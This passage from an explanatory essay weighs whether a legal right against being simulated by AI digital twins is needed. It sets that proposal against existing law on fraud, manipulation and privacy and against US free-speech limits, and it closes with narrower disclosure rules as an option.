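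A right against being simulated would go further and require the target's consent to any digital twin. No country appears to have adopted one. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, but digital twins use questionnaires, texts and past choices. Laws and bills on "digital replicas" mostly protect a person's face and voice, and neither is needed to predict that person's decisions.

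Those who consider existing law sufficient point out that it already punishes the worst uses. Fraud, blackmail and covert work for a foreign power are crimes regardless of how the offender chose an approach. The EU's ban on manipulation also protects part of what Bublitz and Merkel wanted. Its underlying goal is to preserve people's ability to make their own decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The legal scholar Nora Hertz argued in 2023 that freedom of thought, which human rights treaties already guarantee, can cover new threats to the mind if courts interpret it properly.

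A broad right would also be hard to define, for the same reason as a ban on modelling opponents. In the United States, it would probably conflict with freedom of speech. Drug companies' sales staff had used records of what each doctor prescribed to tailor their pitches to that doctor. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling these records, and drug companies from using them for marketing, unless the doctor agreed. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011).

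The dispute is largely about whether a person is wronged when someone predicts her choices accurately and uses the forecast without lying to her. The van seller who accepts €8,100 has not been defrauded, and existing law gives her no remedy. Supporters of a new right see the secret use of her psychology as the injury. Opponents consider the sale an ordinary bargain in which one side prepared better, and they can add that nobody has yet shown how much people lose when others use digital twins of them.

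Narrower rules would avoid some of these problems. Lawmakers could extend New York's duty of disclosure to wages and individually negotiated contracts, or let people everywhere see what a business has inferred about them, as California does for its residents. Either change would keep ordinary preparation legal while removing much of the benefit of secrecy. Neither would restrain a foreign intelligence service, nor would a right against being simulated.
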